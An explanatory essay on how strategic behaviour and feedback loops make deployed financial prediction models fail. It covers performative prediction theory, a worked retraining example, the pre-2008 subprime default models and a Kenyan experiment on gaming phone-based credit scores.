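# How strategic behaviour and feedback make AI-driven financial systems fail

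## Why a model that tests well can fail once it is used

Financial firms use predictive models to decide who gets a loan, which card payments to block, how much to offer for a house and when to buy or sell a security. A predictive model is a formula or program that uses facts about a case to estimate something not yet known, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Analysts fit the model to past records, test it on other past records they held back, and start using it if its estimates are close enough to what happened. In relying on this test, they assume that future cases will resemble past ones. In finance, using the model can itself make that assumption false, because people, including criminals, and other programs respond to decisions based on it.

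Suppose a lender fits a default model to ten years of past borrowers. The model separates good payers from bad ones well on held-out records, and the lender prices its loans for a 3% default rate. After launch, 5% of borrowers default and the lender loses money, although the economy has not changed and the calculations were correct. Some applicants have learned that a low card balance on the day of application improves their score, so they pay the balance down for a week with money from a relative. Others receive a high interest rate because the model puts them at high risk, and the high rate pushes them into default. The test missed both effects because it used records of people who had borrowed before the model was in use.

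### Historical error and deployed error

Write z for one case: a person's features (the facts that go into the model) together with the outcome. Write θ for the settings that define the model, such as the weight on each feature. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) gives a number for how bad the model's estimate is in case z, and the squared difference between estimate and outcome is a common choice. The usual measure of quality is the expected loss, written E, over cases from a fixed distribution D, the population behind the past records:

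historical error of θ = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D

With enough records an analyst can estimate this number closely. The lender's fortunes depend on a different one. Let D(θ) be the distribution of cases that arises when the lender decides by model θ. Then:

deployed error of θ = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ)

The distribution map is the function that gives the resulting distribution for each model the lender might deploy. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) builds its theory around this map and calls the deployed error performative risk. Changing θ changes both the estimates and the population on which they have to be right. The ordinary test measures what the lender needs to know only if the distribution map is constant, so that every model would be used on the same population.

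The gap between the two errors has a simple form. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey that shares its main title with the founding paper, split the deployed error into two parts:

deployed error = error of θ on D + (error of θ on D(θ) − error of θ on D)

The term before the bracket is the historical error. The bracket is the increase, or occasionally the decrease, in error caused by the population's response. An analyst cannot estimate this change from pre-launch records, however many there are, without some knowledge of how people will respond.

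### Two theories and their ancestors

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules whose subjects change their observable features to get a better decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting Contestant, who sees the rule and may change his features, at a cost, before Jury applies it. Jury succeeds when its decision on the changed features matches the true label of the original ones. The paper opens with an example from schools. The number of books in the parents' home correlates strongly with a child's success, so an admissions office might reward it, and parents could then buy books that nobody reads. The correlation in the old data was real, but it came from parents who had no reason to buy books for show.

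Keeping the rule secret is a common defence against gaming, including in credit scoring. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy lasts, because details leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. They proposed choosing a rule by anticipating how people would respond to it, and tested this on data about spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their rule was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. The data were real, but the researchers simulated the spammers' responses using their own cost model, so the experiment supports the method without showing how much real spammers adapt.

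Some of the changes people make to raise a score are real improvements. In the 2025 survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, Podimata distinguishes features that people can change without altering the outcome from features that help to cause it. Opening extra card accounts to raise a credit score does not make an applicant a better borrower, but a student who studies harder to pass an admissions threshold does become a better student. A lender would want to discourage the first kind of change and welcome the second.

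Performative prediction is the study of predictions whose use changes the distribution of the data they are meant to predict. Strategic classification is a special case, in which D(θ) is the population after each person has picked the best response to θ. But the data can also shift when nobody is trying to manipulate the prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation service that recommends the fastest road after a concert. So many drivers take the road that it stops being the fastest.

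Both theories have precursors in economics. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, originally held that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that a model's success in short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can predict the effects of a new policy, because the policy changes the decision rules of the people whose behaviour the model describes. Economists now call this argument the Lucas critique. A lender that replaces its old approval rule with a model is making this kind of policy change on a small scale.

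### A worked example

An example with one feature shows how large the gap between the errors can be and how retraining affects it. Let y be a borrower's true quality and x some behaviour that the lender observes, such as an index of punctual payment. In past records, x has mean 0 and variance 1, and y equals x exactly. The lender fits the rule score = a + b·x and finds the intercept a = 0 and the slope b = 1. Each past borrower's score equals their true quality, so the historical error is zero.

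Once the rule is in use, the half of people who can raise x without changing y raise it by b, the slope of the rule, because a steeper slope rewards the effort more. (This response follows if the effort required grows with the square of the change.) The other half cannot change x. Whether a person can change x is unrelated to y. With b = 1, the people who can change x receive scores one unit too high and everyone else receives the right score, so the mean squared deployed error is ½ × 1² + ½ × 0² = 0.5.

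The lender can easily remove part of that error. Scores are now 0.5 too high on average, so the lender lowers the intercept by 0.5. The movers' scores are then 0.5 too high and the others' 0.5 too low, and the error falls to 0.25. If everybody had been able to raise x by the same amount, the new intercept would have restored perfect accuracy. The remaining error arises because people differ in how much they can raise x and the lender can't tell who belongs to which half. Podimata notes that the basic models assume everyone has the same ability to adapt, which she says is often unrealistic.

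The lender's next step is to retrain, which here means fitting the line again by least squares on the new data. The observed behaviour has variance 1 from true quality plus b²/4 from gaming, because a quantity that equals b for half the people and 0 for the rest has variance b²/4. Its covariance with y is still 1. The least-squares slope is the covariance divided by the variance:

b(next) = 1/(1 + 0.25b²)

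Starting from b = 1, the first retraining lowers the slope to 0.8. A flatter rule gives people less reason to exert themselves, so the next batch of data contains less noise and the fitted slope rises to 0.862. Further retraining gives 0.843, then 0.849, and the slope settles near 0.848, where the deployed error is 0.152. This is a stable point, meaning that retraining leaves the model unchanged because it is already the best fit to the data it produces.

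It is not the best model available. For any slope b, with the intercept up to date, the deployed error is:

(1 − b)² + b⁴/4

The term (1 − b)² is the loss from giving true quality too little weight. The term b⁴/4 is the loss from gaming, which adds noise of variance b²/4 that the rule then multiplies by b. The sum is smallest near b = 0.771, where the error is 0.141. This slope is the performative optimum, the model with the lowest deployed error when everyone's response to it is taken into account.

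| Slope in use | Deployed error | Best slope on the resulting data | Error of that slope on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original rule) | 0.250 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 0.800 (after one retraining) | 0.142 | 0.862 | 0.138 |
| 0.862 (after two retrainings) | 0.157 | 0.843 | 0.157 |
| 0.848 (stable point) | 0.152 | 0.848 | 0.152 |
| 0.771 (performative optimum) | 0.141 | 0.871 | 0.129 |

All the errors in the table assume an up-to-date intercept. In the row for 0.8, one retraining happens to bring the lender close to the optimum, with an error of 0.142. On its fresh data, a slope of 0.862 would reduce the error to 0.138. The lender adopts that slope, people respond to the steeper rule, and the error rises to 0.157. Every step was correct by the ordinary standard of fit to the most recent data.

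### Why the stable point and the optimum differ

The difference lies in what the lender holds fixed when it picks a slope. Suppose slope b′ is in force and the lender considers a candidate b. On the data it has, the candidate's error is (1 − b)² + b²b′²/4. Retraining chooses b as though the gaming would stay at the level that b′ called forth. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero, and then requiring that b and b′ coincide, gives the condition for a stable point:

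2(1 − b) = b³/2

A lender that counts the response lets the gaming rise along with b, and differentiates (1 − b)² + b⁴/4 instead. Its condition is:

2(1 − b) = b³

The left-hand side is the benefit of a slightly steeper slope, and the right-hand side is the harm. A steeper rule gives more weight to the existing noise and also creates more of it, so the harm is twice as large when the lender counts both effects. Retraining leaves out the second effect, so it stops at a slope that is too steep.

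In this example, the lender's error is only about 8 per cent higher at the stable point than at the optimum. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal points lie close together when the loss function is well behaved and the population reacts mildly. In general, however, a stable point need not be optimal, nor an optimal point stable, and retraining may never converge if the population reacts strongly enough.

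One practical advantage of a stable point is that a firm can recognise it. The firm collects data under the current model, fits the best model to those data, and checks whether it gets the same model back. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that to recognise an optimum, the firm would have to compare every possible model on the data each would produce, but it has data only from the models it has tried. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers because the data a firm collects there give it no reason to doubt its model, even if another model would have a lower error.

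The idea of a stable prediction is older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that public economic forecasts must turn out wrong because people act on them. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that some forecast will come true even after publication, provided that the outcome responds to the forecast without jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the argument in one dimension, using a graph of the outcome against the published forecast, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A continuous curve from the left edge of that square to the right must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

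A model's predictions can match outcomes even when the outcomes are bad. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that it is always possible to predict social events accurately, however the predictions influence the data, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. For example, a lender could predict that a group will default and charge it a ruinous interest rate, which then causes the predicted defaults.

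The optimum has a similar weakness. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate it with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on a feature X, equal to +1 or −1, and partly on the forecast itself. The forecast is ½ + θX, and the true chance is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε measures how strongly the forecast fulfils itself. With no feedback, the best θ is μ. With feedback, the stable point is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2 and X = +1, the forecast and the true chance are both 0.75 at the stable point. At the optimum, the forecast is 0.83 and the true chance is only 0.77, yet the expected squared error is lower because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits the existing population better, from steering, which moves the population to where prediction is easier. Either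 can produce a low error after deployment, and the difference would matter to borrowers.

### Four sources of change

The distribution map represents the fact that the data change with the model, but it does not specify the mechanism. At least four mechanisms matter in finance, and they call for different remedies.

People change the features a model uses to score them, as in the worked example and the case of the applicants who clear their card balances for a week. This weakens the link between the feature and the outcome, because the feature now partly reflects the wish for a good score. Kehrenberg and colleagues regard this as the harder of a bank's two feedback problems. The bank might handle the other, in which a high interest rate brings on default, by predicting default separately for each rate it could charge.

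A lender's decisions filter the data it collects, even if applicants' behaviour doesn't change. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes how an applicant's features and outcome enter the next training set only when the decision is favourable. The lender learns whether the people it approved repaid, but not whether those it rejected would have, so it has no observation that could correct a mistaken rejection. The paper treats the case where a high interest rate causes default as a separate loop, because there the decision changes the outcome, not just whether the lender observes it.

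Adversaries search for a model's weak spots. A fraudster with a stolen card can try different kinds of payment until some go through, then repeat the kind that worked. Unlike many borrowers, the fraudster shares no interest with the bank. Early research on adversarial learning, typically applied to spam and computer intrusion, used zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Hardt and colleagues reject that approach for ordinary applicants because a sound decision often serves both sides, as when a good college admits a good student. Small weaknesses in the model also matter more with adversaries, who concentrate on them, so errors that were negligible over past payments can come to account for most of the fraud.

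Other algorithms react to a model's trades. Perdomo and colleagues list stock-price prediction among their examples, since predictions determine trades and trades determine prices. If a firm's program sells because it forecasts a fall in prices, the sale pushes the price down. Other firms' programs take in the lower price and may sell too, and this can happen faster than a person could intervene. The firm's data then depend on its own model and on every other model in the market, including those that other firms are retraining at the same time.

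The basic distribution map, D(θ), assumes that the same model always produces the same data, no matter when the firm deploys it or what it used before. This assumption is tolerable for borrowers who respond once to a published rule, but much less so for a fraudster who remembers last month's filter or a trading program that has adapted to its rivals. In those cases D(θ) describes one moment at best, and researchers have extended the framework to populations whose response depends on the past.

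### Drift that would have happened anyway

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. In a recession more borrowers default, whichever scoring rule their lender uses. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes exogenous shifts like this one, or the ageing of a hospital's patients, from endogenous shifts, which result from deploying the model. One way to separate the two is to add a date to the notation, giving Dₜ(θ). Drift is the change in Dₜ(θ) over time under the same model. The four mechanisms above concern the difference in Dₜ(θ) between one model and another at the same date or, where the others keep learning, between one history of models and another. The practical question is whether the change would have occurred if the lender had used a different model, or none.

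If a lender launches one model everywhere on the same day and the default rate then rises, it can seldom tell from its own records whether the economy weakened or applicants learned how the score works. The difference matters because lenders usually retrain the model in either case. Retraining is sound when the economy is changing slowly, since each new model comes closer to current conditions. But if the model itself caused the change, the new model will alter the data again and may leave the lender worse off than before, as happened when it moved from a slope of 0.8 to 0.862.

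Economic forecasters were in a similar position half a century ago. Lucas observed that their short-term forecasts were good because they often refitted their equations and shifted the intercepts to absorb recent errors. He suspected that the drift they were correcting came partly from people adapting their decisions to changing conditions, though he allowed that some of it had other causes, such as the effect of new technology on production. Forecasters could ignore the adaptation for a quarter or two, but he warned that ignoring it in longer forecasts and in simulations of new policies would lead to "large, unpredictable errors".

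## Mortgage default models before 2008

Investors in American mortgages suffered from errors of this kind before 2008, though the models were ordinary statistical ones rather than modern AI. The models estimated the chance of default from a few recorded facts about each loan, chiefly the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the house's value). Rating agencies and investors used the estimates to value securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to people who have recently missed payments or had other credit problems.

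Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, note that an index tracking insurance on top-rated subprime securities fell by about 45% in the eight months from July 2007. In November 2007, the rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults by about 60% for loans made without documents on the borrower's income or assets. Rajan and colleagues attribute part of the models' failure to lenders changing how they chose borrowers while analysts kept using statistical relationships from an earlier period.

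### Why selling loans weakened screening

In securitisation, a lender sells its mortgages, another firm pools thousands of them, and investors buy tradable claims on the borrowers' payments. The lender gets its cash back and can lend again, but it no longer bears the loss if a borrower defaults. Buyers could typically return a loan only if it defaulted within three months. The share of new subprime loans that lenders securitised rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006.

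Rajan and colleagues distinguish hard from soft information about an applicant. Hard information, such as a credit score or a tax return, is easy for a third party to verify. Soft information is whatever the lender cannot easily document, such as a loan officer's sense that the applicant may soon lose her job or that the appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Gathering it takes an officer's time, and an investor who cannot verify it has no reason to pay more for the loan.

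Their theory treats lending as a game in which the lender has to sell a share α of its loans, picked at random. A simplified version with invented figures shows the incentive. Suppose an interview costs $200 per applicant and prevents bad loans that would have lost an average of $600 per applicant. The lender saves that money only on loans it keeps, so the interview is worth its cost if:

(1 − α) × $600 > $200

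The lender interviews applicants only if it sells less than two-thirds of its loans. In the full model, investors foresee this and pay less for the loans. The lender still gathers soft information about doubtful applicants when the share of loans it sells, α, is low enough, and relies on hard information alone when α is high enough.

Once a lender stops interviewing applicants, the borrowers it accepts are riskier than earlier borrowers with the same recorded features. Suppose that 1,000 people apply with a score of 600 and a small deposit. Of these, 800 have a 5% chance of default and 200 have a 40% chance, but nothing on the application form distinguishes them. If the lender holds interviews and refuses 150 of the risky applicants as a result, about 60 of the 850 it accepts default, or 7%. If it skips the interviews and accepts everyone, 120 of the 1,000 default, or 12%. An analyst who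 fitted a model to the first group would forecast 7% for the second, and could not detect the error from the old records because they contain no outcomes for the 150 people refused. The forecast would stay about right for applicants with high scores, because the lender had little reason to interview them.

The data in this example change because the lender selects borrowers differently, not because anyone manipulates a score. Investors helped cause this by paying the same price for a loan whether or not anyone had interviewed the borrower. The journal version of the paper, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), makes a stronger claim about the incentive, that lenders gained from making loans that rated well on the characteristics they reported to investors, even when unreported characteristics pointed to a worse borrower.

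### A model fitted to the loans of 1997–2000

To test the argument, Rajan and colleagues used data on securitised subprime loans issued from 1997 to 2006, and they report results for first-time home purchases. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, to about 268,000 loans from 1997–2000, when lenders securitised an average of about 35% of subprime loans. The formula used the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type, any early-repayment penalty and level of documentation. They then used the same formula, without refitting it, to forecast defaults within two years for loans issued from 2001 to 2006, when the average securitised share was about 70%.

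| Year of loan | Forecast default rate | Actual default rate | Shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

Subtracting the shortfalls from the actual default rates in the working paper gives the model's forecasts. The forecast default rate halved between 2001 and 2004, partly because the average credit score in the sample rose from 611 to 639, which made borrowers look safer. The actual rate fell much less and then climbed. For 2006 loans, the model predicted less than a quarter of the defaults that occurred. Even this understates the error, because the data ended in May 2008, leaving the last of those loans less than two years to default.

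The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios, the borrowers a lender would have learned most about from soft information. Among 2006 loans, a credit score 70 points higher was associated with an error about a third smaller. The researchers also refitted separate models each year for fully documented loans and for loans with little or no documentation. Errors for the two groups were nearly equal in 2001 and 2002, but by 2006 the models underpredicted defaults by 20.1 percentage points on low-documentation loans and 9.8 points on fully documented ones. Lenders made both kinds of loan in largely the same neighbourhoods, so local unemployment is unlikely to explain the gap.

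A placebo test used low-documentation loans issued in 1999 and 2000, when securitisation was still fairly low. As expected, forecasts based on the preceding years' loans had an average error of about zero. Such a model could therefore predict defaults on new loans as long as lenders kept choosing borrowers in the same way.

Interest rates give more direct evidence that lenders stopped using soft information. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios together explained about 3% of the variation in borrowers' rates in 1997 and about 50% by 2006. The spread of rates among borrowers with the same score also narrowed, about three times as fast for scores below 600 as for higher ones. The narrowing counts against another explanation, in which securitisation gave lenders cheaper funds and they knowingly took on riskier borrowers. Lenders who could still tell those borrowers apart would have charged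 them different rates, and the spread would have widened.

Investors in the theoretical model anticipate the fall in loan quality, but real investors seem to have had little protection against it. Top-rated securities are protected by junior securities, which absorb the first losses. If rating agencies had foreseen the defaults, they would have required more junior securities in the pools where the statistical model's errors were largest. In pools of 2005 and 2006 loans, Rajan and colleagues found at best a weak relationship between the share of junior securities and the size of the model's errors.

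### The cutoff at a credit score of 620

The comparison across years is limited because much else changed between 1997 and 2006 and the researchers could not see how much each lender securitised. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) sought a sharper test in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* They argued that mortgage buyers followed a rule of thumb and were much more willing to take loans to borrowers with credit scores above 620 than below. A borrower with a score of 621 is about as risky as one with 619, if anything slightly safer. If loans just above the line default more often, a natural explanation is that lenders examined those applicants less carefully because they expected to sell the loans.

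Loans above the line did default more often than loans below it, around 20% more often in an earlier draft by Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2008). All the loans in the comparison were securitised, and the two groups had similar recorded risks and loan terms. In the published article, the result applies only to loans for which screening and soft information matter.

Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, argue instead that the credit-score cutoffs came from guidelines for making loans, not for securitising them. In their account, lenders adopted the cutoffs in response to underwriting guidelines from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from American lenders. A lender could sensibly use a cutoff even if it kept every loan. A close investigation costs about the same for every applicant but uncovers more trouble among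 people with low scores, so the lender might investigate applicants below 620 and approve those above it more readily. Defaults would then jump at 620 even without securitisation. Bubb and Kaufman also found that lenders changed their screening at cutoffs where the probability of securitisation did not change. They conclude that the cutoffs cannot show whether securitisation weakened screening.

If Bubb and Kaufman are right, the jump at 620 is still evidence that careful screening prevents defaults that recorded features don't predict, but not that selling loans made lenders less careful. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) offer broader support for the link between selling loans and weaker screening, using data on loans that lenders sold and loans that banks kept. They report that both the rate and the speed of securitisation affected screening,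 but claim this only for low-documentation subprime loans. Bubb and Kaufman's objection applies to any part of that evidence that relies on cutoffs. The default forecasts of Rajan and colleagues do not use the cutoff, and the forecast errors follow the pattern that weaker screening would produce, but their evidence for the cause remains circumstantial.

### Borrowers who bought a better score

Some borrowers with poor credit changed the information lenders saw by paying to become authorised users on the card accounts of strangers with excellent records, a practice known as piggybacking. An authorised user can use a cardholder's account without being legally liable for the debt. The stranger's payment history then counted towards the buyer's credit score, although it was no evidence that the buyer would repay. Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) explain in *Credit Where None Is Due?*, a Federal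 Reserve study, that US rules require lenders to consider authorised-user accounts when the user is the cardholder's spouse. Card companies generally report all authorised users without saying which are spouses, so the designers of credit scores had to treat them all alike.

Mortgage lenders were especially worried, according to the trade publication insideARM. The credit bureau Equifax claimed that piggybacking had never affected two competing scores, VantageScore and its own Equifax Risk Score 3.0. Fair Isaac, which produces the widely used FICO score, changed its formula to separate genuine authorised users from people who had paid to be added to an account. It kept the method secret, and Hardt and colleagues doubt that this kind of defence can last. Outsiders guessed that the company compared surnames and addresses, or discounted cards with implausibly many users. Some cards reportedly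 had as many as 100.

Avery and colleagues at the Federal Reserve simulated how much piggybacking could raise a credit score. On their own scale, which is not the FICO scale, people with the lowest scores would have gained about 7 to 10 points. Someone who started at about 6 would have ended at about 16. In the published version, Canner, Brevoort and Avery (2013) warn that piggybacking may help people obtain credit they would not otherwise have qualified for. The simulation did not measure how many people used piggybacking or how many of them later defaulted.

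Piggybacking probably explains little of the error in the mortgage models. Rajan and colleagues reasoned that a manipulated score should drop soon after the borrower gets the loan, and they looked for such drops in separate data that tracked scores after origination. Drops within a year were more common among borrowers with high scores, whereas the default model had erred most on those with low scores. They were also no more common for low-documentation loans than for fully documented ones. The test could miss a purchased account that stayed on the borrower's record for more than a year. Even then, a lender who read the full credit report might have noticed the manipulation, so failing to read it would itself be weak screening.

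### Separating behaviour from house prices

Falling house prices also caused defaults. A borrower in difficulty can sell a house that has gained value and repay the loan, but the sale won't cover the debt if the price has fallen far enough. Rajan and colleagues use timing to separate this effect from the change in lending. August 2007 was the first month in which a national house-price index was lower than it had been two years earlier. Loans issued up to 2004 had completed their first two years by then, yet the model underpredicted their defaults by 4 to 8 points. Adding house prices to the model made little difference for loans issued from 2001 to 2004.

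For later loans, the model's inputs included the actual growth of house prices in each borrower's state over the two years after the loan. No forecaster could have had this information at the time, so the test allows generously for the effect of house prices.

| Model | Shortfall for 2005 loans (points) | Shortfall for 2006 loans (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted once, to loans from 1997–2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
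| Refitted on all loans up to the previous year | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted, with later house prices included | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Refitting reduced the error because the newer loans already reflected some of the change in lending, along with anything else that had changed. House prices then accounted for 3.4 of the remaining 8.3 points for 2005 loans and for 9.0 of the remaining 15.1 points for 2006 loans. The errors left over were still larger for low-documentation loans.

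Weaker screening may not explain all of the remaining error. In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) tested default models on loans issued between 2004 and 2016, including years after 2008 when private securitisation had almost disappeared. Both logistic regression and machine-learning methods could be very inaccurate on loans from years outside their training data. Kiefer and Mayock attribute this to changes in how well a borrower's recorded features predict later events that trigger default. They found that training on a mixture of good and bad economic conditions generally made logistic models more stable, but did little for a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Rajan and colleagues had warned that a longer history could make predictions worse by mixing periods in which lenders behaved differently.

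Weaker screening and falling house prices may also have reinforced each other, a possibility that Rajan and colleagues allow for but do not model. A borrower whose income was too low for the payments might keep up with them by borrowing more against the house while prices rose, then default when prices fell. A lender who interviewed the borrower might have refused the loan, but the calculation would attribute the default to house prices.

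## A field experiment in Kenya on gaming a phone-based score

The mortgage records could not show how the same people would have behaved under a different rule, but an experimenter can change the rule and observe the response. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, did this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The researchers paid participants according to how they used their phones, measured how easily participants could fake each habit, and compared an ordinary scoring rule with one that accounted for the faking. As far as the researchers know, nobody had tested such a rule on real people before. Their design comes from strategic classification.

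### The institution moves first

The institution publishes a rule f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) any set of features. A person who starts with features x then chooses features y to maximise the value of the decision minus the cost of the change:

f(y) − c(x, y)

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection on this scale. A rejected person therefore changes their features only if some accepted set costs less than 2 to reach, and picks the set that costs least. People the rule already accepts change nothing. The institution wants its decisions to match the true labels of the original features. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds.

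If a place at the school that rewards books in the home is worth $1,000 to every family and a book costs $10, a family will buy up to 99 books to get in. If the school wants children whose homes had more than 50 books, it can require 150. A family with 51 books will buy the 99 it needs, but a family with 50 won't buy any, because the 100 it needs would cost as much as the place is worth. The school admits exactly the children it wanted, but many families have bought books they will never read.

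Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient method exists whenever costs are separable, which means that they have the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

Here c₂(y) depends on the destination, and c₁(x) is the amount subtracted for a person's starting point. Under such a cost function, a person can get in if the lowest c₂(y) among accepted destinations is less than c₁(x) + 2. Whatever rule the institution publishes, it ends up accepting the people whose c₁(x) is above some threshold, so it can only choose the threshold. An algorithm can find a nearly optimal threshold from a moderate number of labelled examples, even where the true pattern would be too complex for a computer to learn in the ordinary way, because gaming blurs the finer distinctions.

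With other cost functions, finding the best rule can become intractable. Accepting one set of features also lets in everyone who can reach it at low cost, so each choice interacts with all the others. Hardt and colleagues show that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false, no efficient algorithm can reliably come close to the best rule for every cost function. This holds even if costs behave like ordinary distances. They also describe an intermediate case, in which the cost is the smallest of k separable costs and the computing time grows exponentially with k.

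Later work found that simpler versions of the task are hard too. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding even a local optimum, a rule that no small change improves, is as hard as other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) considers rules that add up weighted features, as many credit scores do. It proves that finding the rule with the lowest error on the training sample after everyone has responded is NP-hard if people value the decision in arbitrarily different ways, even if changing a feature is equally difficult for everyone. The paper leaves open whether another learning method could be efficient.

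These results describe the worst case, which a lender that uses only a few features may never face. A more immediate difficulty is that a real lender, unlike the institution in the game, does not know the cost function. The experiment in Kenya was largely an attempt to measure that function.

### Why differences between people do the damage

Björkegren and colleagues model a decision that is an amount of money, such as a credit limit, rather than a yes or no. With one behaviour x, the rule pays α + βx. Each person has a natural level x₀, and moving away from it costs ½c(x − x₀)². The person therefore maximises

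α + βx − ½c(x − x₀)²

The gain from one more unit of x is β, and its cost is c(x − x₀). Setting these equal gives

x = x₀ + β/c

Behaviour moves from its natural level in the direction the rule rewards, and moves further when the weight is larger or the cost is lower. With many behaviours, β becomes a list of weights and the cost becomes a matrix C, which allows for cases where faking one behaviour makes another easier to fake. The formula is then x = x₀ + C⁻¹β, the natural level plus the inverse cost matrix times the rule's weights.

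Substituting the one-behaviour response into the rule gives a score of α + βx₀ + β²/c. If c is the same for everybody, gaming raises all scores by β²/c, and a lower intercept α restores accuracy, as it would have in the earlier worked example. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) simulate this case in their online appendix and find that accuracy stays the same however easy gaming becomes, although people waste effort on it.

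If c differs between people, the intercept can remove only the average effect. When the ability to game is unrelated to natural behaviour and true quality, and the other terms are correct, the mean squared error that remains is

β⁴ × variance of 1/c

The noise term in the earlier worked example, b⁴/4, is a special case in which 1/c was 1 for half the borrowers and 0 for the rest. The institution can limit this noise by reducing β, the weight on x. The harm falls with the fourth power of β, so a modest cut removes much of it, but the institution then uses less of the genuine information in x.

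Differences in how easily people can game a score can also help the institution. In one of the appendix's simulations, the people with the highest true values found gaming easiest, so a faked score was a sign of a high true value. The squared error of an ordinary regression fell from 24.6 on the training data to 20.5 in use, and the error of a rule that anticipated gaming was only 10.4. When the people with the lowest true values found gaming easiest, the ordinary regression's error rose to 80.1 and the error of the rule that anticipated gaming rose to 29.5.

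The damage was far larger in another simulation, where half the people found gaming ten times as easy as the other half. Ordinary regression had an error of 0.25 on the training data and about 4,200 in use, while the rule that anticipated gaming had errors of 7.3 and 6.9. Retraining on only the latest data made the rule alternate between two bad versions. Retraining on all the data collected so far worked much better, eventually reaching an error of 7.2. Björkegren and colleagues chose the settings to show a case where gaming matters a great deal, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but don't show how large the effect usually is.

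### Measuring the cost of faking phone use

Digital lenders in Kenya offer small loans through phone apps, which collect data on how applicants use their phones and turn it into a credit score. According to a 2018 estimate, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Borrowers were already adapting to this scoring. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people listed the hope of a larger loan among their top five reasons for saving in mobile-money accounts. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals, then took $30,000 in a day.

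The researchers built an app called Smart Sensing that worked in a similar way. It ran in the background and recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, including the number and timing of calls and texts, apps in use, battery level and location. Every Wednesday it offered each participant a new "challenge" with a reward. The Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, paid the earnings by mobile money a week later. Payments averaged a few dollars a week, about the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time.

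In control weeks the reward did not depend on behaviour, so the app recorded how each person normally behaved. In other weeks the challenge paid for one behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers chose both the behaviour and the amount at random, and some participants lost money for each act instead of earning it. Random assignment let the researchers attribute a difference between control weeks and other weeks to the incentive rather than to a busy week or a talkative person.

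They used these responses to estimate costs for more than 60 behaviours. In the model, dividing a reward of one cent by the cost gives the number of extra acts per week by a typical participant:

| Behaviour | Estimated cost | Extra acts per week for a reward of one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Text sent or received between 6pm and 10pm | 0.057 | 18 |
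| Call made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Call with someone not in the phone's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Different person who texts the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts cost little and were the easiest behaviour to fake. Incoming calls were harder to fake than outgoing ones because they need another person's help. Complicated measures, such as how much a person's texting varies from day to day, were harder to fake than simple counts. Rewarding one behaviour could also change another. Participants paid for missed incoming calls sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them.

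The estimates for individual behaviours are imprecise. In a direct comparison, a reward of one cent per text raised the number of texts by an estimated 24.5 a week, with a standard error (the usual measure of sampling uncertainty) of 16.1. The evidence that people responded to the rewards at all is much stronger. If they had not responded, a joint test across behaviours would produce so strong a result less than once in a thousand tries (p < 0.001).

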